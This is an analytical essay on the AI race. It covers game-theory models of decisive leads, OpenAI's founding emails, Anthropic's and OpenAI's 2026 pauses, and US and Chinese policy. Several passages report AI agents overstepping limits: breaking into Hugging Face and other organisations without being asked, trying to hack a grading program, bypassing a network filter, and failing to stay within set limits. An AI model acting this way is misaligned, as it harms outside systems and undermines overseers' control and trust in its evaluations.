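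In Sytsma's model, acting early helps the follower far more than acting late, so a government can't safely wait until it is sure which of the two cases it is in. He suggests watching how quickly AI use and investment grow instead of waiting for AI to pass a particular test. But a government that does this could mistake an ordinary boom for the start of permanent dominance. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human workers and that people can deploy it reliably. Both assumptions make a runaway lead more likely.

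Stokes divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases: neither country has AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur together because AGI may not arrive at a definite moment or in a way that outsiders can observe. He recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. That preparation makes sense only if the United States could still catch up after coming second.

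### Whether it helps to know who is ahead

Governments will therefore have to act on rough guesses about who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that whether better information would make governments safer depends on how decisive the race is.

Their model builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, except that the higher score only makes winning more likely. If a country's lead, after subtracting what it spends on safety, is *d*, its chance of winning is

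1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. When *m* is low, cutting safety hardly improves a country's chances, so both stay careful. When *m* is high, a small cut can win the race.

According to a footnote in the paper, models of war use the same parameter for offensive advantage. People will see a slight edge as very valuable if they believe that attackers win or that a small lead is enough to win.

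An extreme case, in which the higher score always wins, shows the effect of information. Suppose enmity is 0.9, so that losing is almost as bad as a disaster, each country's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the leader's capability is 0.8. If each country knows only its own capability, the paper's formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.8/1.9, or 0.42, whatever its rival's capability.

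| Rival's capability | Chance of disaster if capabilities are secret | Chance of disaster if both can see them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 58% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 33% |

A leader that can see its rival close behind cuts safety to avoid being overtaken. One that can see its rival far behind relaxes. Without this knowledge, it chooses something in between. (The figures in the table are worked out from the formulas and do not appear in the paper.)

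Averaged over all possible gaps, openness is safer when races are not very decisive but can be more dangerous when they are. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the switch happens at an *m* of about 6. They also find that countries are at least as safe when they don't even know their own capability, because neither country can tell whether cutting safety would help.

They illustrate this with historical cases. Sputnik showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a race both countries could see, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret, so its rivals did not know there was anyone to race against. Most countries can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and they accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also cite the missile gap, when secrecy led the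 United States to believe wrongly that it was behind.

The cases fit the model, but each has other explanations. South Africa's neighbours could hardly have built a bomb in reply, and the treaty offers its members help with civilian nuclear power. During the atomic bomb project, beliefs about decisiveness changed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 44 tons to a pound. By 1942 scientists were confident enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and the American government greatly increased spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a race becoming more decisive. But even without a rival, officials would spend more on a project once they thought it would work.

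For AI, this means publishing a six-month gap could calm some governments and alarm others. The news gives a government no reason to hurry if it thinks models spread quickly and a small lead is worth little. But a government that expects runaway progress in AI research soon may think six months is close enough to compete for the lead. In the model, everyone agrees on how decisive the race is, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a country might cut safety merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could add danger needlessly.

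### Why a slowdown depends on seeing inside laboratories

Secrecy does more harm when companies are trying to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that want only profit. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than companies can develop AI. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this risk by developing AI only as fast as safety research advances. Each keeps to this pace because the other threatens to race too if it sees a breach.

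Each company sees only the models the other has released. If there is a delay between finishing a model and releasing it, a company can race in secret during that time and have a lead it can keep by the time its rival finds out.

In an invented example, safety research moves at half the speed of all-out development. All-out development raises a company's own profits at a rate of 60% a year and cuts its rival's by 50%. The companies discount future profits at 20% a year, and getting ahead of safety research brings a constant 8% yearly risk of disaster. By the paper's formulas, keeping to the slowdown is worth 6.7 years of current profits to each company, and racing from the start is worth 5.6.

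| Delay before the rival finds out | Value of secretly breaking the slowdown | Value of keeping to it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 12 months | 7.0 | 6.7 |

The slowdown can last only if the delay is no more than about nine months, but this limit depends on how dangerous the companies think AI is. If they put the yearly risk at 15%, the slowdown can survive a delay of more than two and a half years. Below 5%, racing is the better choice for them even with full transparency. Above 30%, the slowdown can survive any delay because the danger alone deters them from racing. Transparency therefore determines whether the slowdown lasts only when the companies think the risk is moderate.

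Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by letting outsiders watch their internal work, for example by having evaluators inside the laboratory, because this shortens the delay. A shorter delay doesn't guarantee a slowdown, though, since in their model both companies may race however short it is, because each expects the other to.

This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues' result that openness can make a close race worse. The results differ because countries in their model choose a safety level once, so they can use information about a rival only to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep changing speed, so they can use the information to enforce restraint. Openness is therefore more likely to help if there is already an agreement to enforce.

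The race in Fudenberg and Koh's model also has no permanent winner. A company that races in secret earns higher profits, but its rival stays in business. A company would be much more tempted to break the slowdown if it thought a few months of secret racing could win the race for good.

### Claims that nobody could check

A RAND exercise gives some idea of how people advise a government when they can't check what they are told. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how groups played out a crisis called Two Moonshots six times, with someone acting as the president's national security adviser. In the scenario, American intelligence first reported that China had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold that it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for support.

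The players had to judge for themselves whether a 12-month programme was realistic and whether the company had AGI. The company wanted help, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. They also often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Investment and looser energy rules would be useful even if the company's claims were false, but sharing secrets with a company that had exaggerated would be harder to undo.

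Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about safety than about falling behind were more willing to give up some of the lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

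All the players faced the same crisis, so the facts alone can't explain why their advice differed. But the organisers didn't assign beliefs at random, and a player who already distrusted China may have found a lasting advantage easier to believe in. The players were also giving advice in an exercise where no one could be hurt. Rich Girven describes the purpose of the series as preparing for such decisions, not predicting them. The result would be stronger if the organisers had told some groups that rivals could copy AGI within months and others that they couldn't.

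### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when nobody is sure what anyone else has. She draws on Jervis's point that states that can't tell what a rival's new capability is for will assume the worst. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that countries might be safer if they moved to AGI quickly and fairly openly, because a longer period of uncertainty creates more chances to misjudge.

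She also expects AGI itself to help. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out and show leaders how an opponent would probably read their next move. If rival governments used similar methods, they might at least agree on what would probably happen. She accepts that such a system could repeat flawed assumptions or make rare mistakes that leaders accept too readily, and she proposes shared procedures for handling errors.

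To illustrate with invented figures, a 2% yearly chance of war during the uncertain period would add up to about 33% over twenty years, but only about 10% over five. If hurrying raised the yearly chance to 8%, five years would be about as dangerous as twenty at 2%. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself a danger, because companies already cut corners on safety under competitive pressure and governments will struggle to keep up. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that AI would do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period would be short even without hurrying.

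Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can follow each other's progress through published test results and the scale of training. The disputes over Astra and Sol show how misleading test results can be, even when a company publishes them and outsiders repeat the test. Kreps recognises that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. The collection's editors similarly worry that competition may make governments and companies less willing to be open. If so, a faster race could shorten the uncertain period but make progress harder to follow while it lasts.

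The effect of uncertainty also depends on what governments are uncertain about. Kreps mainly worries about governments not knowing a rival's abilities and intentions. But doubt about whether a decisive lead is possible at all can make restraint easier, as Patell and Guest argue. In the earlier example based on Powell's condition, if rapid, open progress raised the laggard's estimate of the chance that a decisive lead is possible from 20% to 60%, the laggard would understand its position better and attack.

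## What AI companies' words and actions show

Executives who talk about AI in public know that customers, investors and regulators are listening. OpenAI's founders were more candid in emails they sent each other between 2015 and 2018. The emails became public because one of the founders, Elon Musk, later sued the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from the court case and others that OpenAI (2024) released in its own defence. Each side chose emails that helped its case, but the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit.

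### Fear of Google DeepMind

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was almost certainly no. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before.

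Altman's email shows that he cared who developed advanced AI first, but he didn't explain why. Musk gave a reason in February 2016, when he wrote that a DeepMind win would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and said they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create one. That fear implies a belief in a decisive lead, because a laboratory that others could soon overtake couldn't establish a dictatorship.

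OpenAI's founders don't seem to have thought that AI favours attackers. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to *Wired* suggesting that many agents with similar abilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Someone who expected attacks to be easy would also have worried about giving bad actors those abilities.

Musk also thought time was running out. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and in December he wrote that it needed billions of dollars a year "immediately or forget it". But any start-up founder might write similar emails about a much bigger competitor.

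The emails about secrecy are harder to explain by commercial motives such as protecting products, because OpenAI had no profit-making arm until 2019. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that if AI improved very suddenly and unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although openness was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

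Money soon mattered too. By 2017 the founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they negotiated with Musk over turning OpenAI into a company. Musk wanted control of the company, so Brockman and Sutskever raised the danger of dictatorship in an email. He replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, so they had risked a major donor's support by objecting. They also had an ordinary reason to object, because Musk wanted more than half the shares. In their email, they admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions.

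In 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". DeepMind did not build AGI in that time. As with the German bomb, fear of a rival helps explain why OpenAI began, but in this case it also produced more competitors. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and started xAI in 2023, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Tan's "saviour premium" may have played a part. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI would not destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race", but he also thought it was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

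### Why Anthropic competes

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a different reason for building frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that many organisations could build powerful AI, so a careful one could reduce the overall risk by getting the others to copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

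This argument assumes only that others will build AI anyway and that Anthropic can influence how they do it, so it doesn't require any of the three beliefs. Amodei says he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But the argument gives Anthropic a reason to hurry, because he thinks the leading company has the most influence. He also admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company in second place can still set an example.

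In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This is closer to a belief in a decisive lead. But a start-up asking for money has good reason to say this, and Anthropic may have meant only that the winners would dominate the market.

The prediction that someone would pull away has not come true so far. Amodei now thinks the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to his proposals. Google says a model it released in November 2026 ranks first on one index of coding agents. Anthropic has kept building frontier models anyway, so either its leaders still expect this to happen or they had other reasons.

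Anthropic's claims about China are more consistent. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) said that the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap was access to advanced chips and the tools to make them. He also said that in September 2025 Anthropic had stopped serving companies majority-owned from China and other restricted regions, wherever in the world they operate. Profit alone might not justify turning away paying customers. But the ban also makes it harder for competitors to copy Anthropic's models, which Anthropic later accused three Chinese companies of doing.

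### From a promise to pause to a call to slow down

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

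The new rule resembles a result from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Anthropic might have adopted the rule because it feared that a rival would win permanently, but fear of losing customers would have given it much the same reason.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, an American think tank, they asked the United States government to build the capacity to "pace" AI research done by AI, through international coordination. They were asking for a way to slow down together, which the players in a prisoner's dilemma lack. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September, so the letter is better evidence of what the employees wanted than of what they would give up for it.

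That month Amodei (2026) supported the same cause in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that in July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. They had also tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

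Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

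### The limit that China sets

In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei supports American companies slowing down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He warns that a Chinese lead would put China in a position to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He is expressing a belief that a lead can be decisive, but he means a country's lead rather than a company's.

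The American lead over China leaves little room for the slowdown the Anthropic co-founder wants. His second essay puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If the companies can slow down only by the length of their lead, they can't gain a year or two unless China slows down as well or the lead grows. This helps explain why he also wants the steps listed in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures to stop rivals from training on the answers of American models.

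In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". He has since become much keener on slowing down, but his view of China has hardly changed. That view therefore seems to limit how much he would slow down, but not to determine how fast he wants to go.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei hasn't shown how a better model leads to military domination. Like Fearon, he points out that new weapons also need factories, materials and trained people. He would worry about a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks on American weapons that American systems could neither detect nor recover from, more than about a lead in model rankings, which might disappear with the next release.

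Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. This is a little unfair, because in the passage he quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control and would be dangerous even if they didn't. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out. That lead would also make the laggard in Powell's condition more likely to attack.

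Altman agreed with the September essay and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Hassabis, who OpenAI's founders had feared might become a dictator, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

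Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, since Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Yet a month earlier he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He and Amodei both want to hold China back, but they disagree about the pace at home. Their companies' positions may partly explain the disagreement. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up, and a shared slowdown could leave Meta stuck behind them.

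### What the companies held back

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their work in 2026.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
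| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Most training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

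OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses. Reports differ on what caused OpenAI's pause in September. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that bypassed a network filter during training on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set.

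OpenAI soon had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had solved AISI's Zero Energy range by early December. Shelving the previous model may have made Astra safer, but it didn't keep OpenAI from the frontier for long.

Anthropic's latest pause became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had postponed the start of training from November to January and would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. It had also recently stopped the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work over several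 months and was moving more than a hundred others, while small-scale research continued.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones, except for work on safety and security. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the car should stop, and he sees Amodei as offering to slow to 85 km/h.

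Häggström estimates how much time the waits could add by supposing that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited for the new one.

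### Three explanations

A belief in a decisive lead, ordinary commercial rivalry and fear of liability would each lead a company to behave somewhat differently.

| | Belief in a decisive lead | Commercial rivalry | Fear of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Rare unless rivals stop too, and research stops last | Short, when an accident or theft would cost more than the delay | Soon after an incident, and aimed at what went wrong |
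| Secrecy | Hide the best models and use them for research | Guard methods but advertise results | Admit as little as possible about incidents |
| Prices | Whatever pays for the most chips | Whatever brings the most profit | Higher for risky uses, or no sale at all |
| Release dates | Late or never for the best models | As soon as a model will sell | Once the company can document its precautions |

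A company that expected runaway AI research would protect its research and let its products wait. Anthropic did nearly the opposite in the autumn of 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay. Two more models followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Meanwhile, Anthropic delayed training its next model. The 14-day rule also restricts what a believer in runaway research would most want to use new models for. The rule holds back the general release of newer models too, which fits the belief somewhat better.

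This is evidence against the strongest version of the belief, in which a few weeks could decide everything, but it is consistent with a milder version. By Amodei's figures, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, so a company could believe that losing the lead would be disastrous and still give up a little of it. He called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker. He may also fear losing control of AI more than losing the race. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which gives someone with that fear a reason to slow down.

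The Mythos delay looks more like what a believer in offensive advantage would do, since it could have let Anthropic keep the benefits of its best model to itself. But Amodei later wrote that holding the model back had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He seems to mean a lead in the market, because a company that uses a model in its own research gets much the same research lead whether or not customers can buy it. In his second essay, he does refer to giving up parts of Anthropic's "commercial lead".

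The commercial stakes are large enough to explain fast development. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was preparing to sell shares, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. xAI had raised $20 billion in one funding round. Investors who pay such prices expect growth, whatever executives believe about AI and global dominance.

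Commercial motives can also explain a short pause. Suppose that a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a quarter. At $65 billion a year, having it six weeks late would cost a little under $2 billion in sales. At the company's $1.3 trillion valuation, the delay would pay for itself if it lowered by just 0.3 percentage points the chance of a theft or accident that halved that value. (The assumptions are invented, and the calculation ignores customers who leave for a rival and don't come back.)

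A slowdown imposed on everyone could be better still for the company in front. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race, which is a reason to be wary of letting Amodei set its pace. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would let them shut out newcomers. Self-interest could explain why Anthropic wants a law, but it explains the company's own delay less well, because its rivals were free to keep working during it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

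The share offering makes the delay even harder to interpret. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in a document for investors, which warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and reduce revenue. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something. But no outsider saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when to resume. A competitor deciding whether to slow down in return would have had to take Anthropic's word. The shares rose about 8% on the morning the second essay appeared, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

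Fear of liability fits OpenAI's actions better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents and covered the kinds of work that had gone wrong. But OpenAI also published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. A company worried mainly about lawsuits might not have done so, although Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay. According to Mynavi News, he also wants companies to remain liable for damage caused by their carelessness even if they follow the new safety rules. Someone worried mainly about liability would ask for the rules to shield companies that follow them.

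Prices are weak evidence of whether an AI company mainly wants profit or wants to reach superintelligence first. A developer that cared only about getting there first would still need money for chips, so it might charge about as much as a profit-seeking company. Secrecy about today's models is ambiguous too, since the stricter security on Anthropic's computing clusters protects it from both Chinese spies and American competitors.

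The pauses show that companies under heavy competitive pressure can stop some work for weeks, and can give up a planned release, without being legally required to. They don't show that a company would wait while a rival pulled decisively ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic had embarrassing incidents in the same summer and faced similar pressure to respond, so each could expect the other to lose time. Anthropic's delay until January is slightly stronger evidence that a company would wait, because Google kept releasing models, but six weeks is still shorter than the usual gaps between the leading laboratories.

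## What the US and Chinese governments' words and actions show

Amodei would slow American AI only as much as its lead over China's allows, so a longer slowdown would require an agreement between the two governments. The governments also control Chinese companies' access to American chips. Washington decides which chips they may buy, and Beijing decides which of those they may use.

### What American officials say

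In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). American officials have rarely come closer to treating AGI as a finish line. But the commission only advises Congress, and people with more power have been vaguer about what winning means.

The White House called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. In it, officials wrote that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A government could say nearly the same about aircraft or mobile networks, where the leader earns more and has some military advantages but its rivals stay in business. This is evidence that officials believe in a first-mover advantage, but not necessarily a decisive one.

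The Defense Department was more explicit about safety. In its AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment (alignment means getting an AI to do what people intend). He also wanted the armed forces to be able to use new models within 30 days of public release. This is racing in the strict sense, because he was willing to give up some safety to stay ahead of rivals. But he expected the military AI race to continue for the foreseeable future, whereas someone who believed in a permanent win for the first to arrive would expect it to end.

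In September 2026, President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two months later, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he also said the United States would not allow anything "to control or stifle" AI. The Industrial Revolution gave Britain a long lead, but Germany and the United States eventually overtook it, so the comparison doesn't imply that a lead in AI would be permanent.

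Trump now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In American documents, the term may therefore mean AI in general, so its use isn't evidence that officials expect AI far more capable than people.

Other officials have been just as emphatic about China. *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI to the spider that gave Spider-Man his powers and said it could create a superhero or a supervillain, with the United States as the superhero.

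### Money and rules

What officials spend and give up should be better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The 2024 figure was only about 0.2% of the department's total request. By comparison, the Manhattan Project at its peak took about 0.4% of American economic output in a year, which would be more than $100 billion today.

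In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his administration compared to the Manhattan Project. But its stated goal is to use AI for scientific research at the national laboratories, not to beat China to AGI.

A government that expected the winner of the AI race to dominate could still spend little itself, because private companies are already spending far more than a new Manhattan Project would cost. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, American technology firms plan to invest over $500 billion a year in AI from 2025 to 2027. Low public spending therefore doesn't prove that officials think a lead would be worth little. But officials who expected the winner to dominate would presumably also want to guard the results, and Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

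Deregulation is hard to interpret too. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. The Action Plan promised to remove more barriers. But in January 2025 he also told agencies to repeal ten rules of any kind for each new one, so he would probably have cut AI rules even if China had no AI industry.

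### Selling chips to a rival

Export controls are a better test because they cost American companies money. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The next month the administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Trump first tightened limits on chip sales to China, then loosened them. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%. Rules issued in January 2026 required outside testing and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

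On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened controls again, this time to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* calls this an attempt to close a loophole.

Whether the sales fit a belief in a decisive lead depends on what kind of victory officials have in mind. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military view of winning from an economic one. A government that expects to fight a war with AI weapons has reason to keep the best chips from its rival and from any country that might pass them on. A government seeking economic supremacy might see AI more like oil and want other countries to buy from its companies.

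The economic view seems to have become more influential in Washington. A writer in Phenomenal World (2025) argued that the consensus that national security should come before selling key technology to rivals was breaking down. The Trump administration's new priority was to export an "American AI technology stack" of chips, data storage and models.

Officials who favour the sales also defend them on strategic grounds. They argue that if Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, they will buy less from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, leaving it less money to improve its products. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The argument could be right, but only if the race lasts long enough for the lost sales to slow Huawei's progress.

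In a hypothetical example, Chinese chipmakers without foreign competition at home produce 5 units of computing power in the first year and double their output every year, reaching 40 units in the fourth. If the United States sells China 10 units a year, the Chinese chipmakers lose customers and produce only 3, 5, 8 and 13 units over the same four years.

| End of year | Total China has gained without American sales | Total with American sales |
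|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13 |
| 2 | 15 | 28 |
| 3 | 35 | 46 |
| 4 | 75 | 69 |

The chip sales help China for three years and leave it slightly worse off by the end of the fourth. Someone who expects a decisive lead within two years should therefore refuse to sell, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades might sell. David Sacks defended chip sales on the ground that they would hold Huawei back, but he also said that "every month counts", which implies that China's early gains should worry him most.

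The revenue is also too small to explain why the US government would allow the sales if it expected them to help China gain a decisive lead. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. The government's 25% share would be $12.5 billion, less than 2% of what the United States spends on defence. The sales are therefore good evidence that the officials who approved them don't expect a lead to become decisive soon, or don't think the chips would affect who gets it. But the officials may instead have given in to Nvidia's lobbying without thinking much about AGI.

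Mast has acted more consistently with his words. In December 2025 he introduced a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips much as it can block arms sales. Senator Jim Banks, who spoke alongside him in June 2026 and called the AI race a "moral race", had sponsored a bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Both men are in the president's party, so the disagreement doesn't simply follow party lines. The disagreement fits the idea that people who see the race as more decisive will give up more to win it, though members of Congress also don't have to negotiate a trade deal with Xi Jinping.

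### What China's plans suggest

China's official plans set targets for becoming a leader in AI, but most of their detail is about using it. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation AI Development Plan*, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The guidelines aim for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

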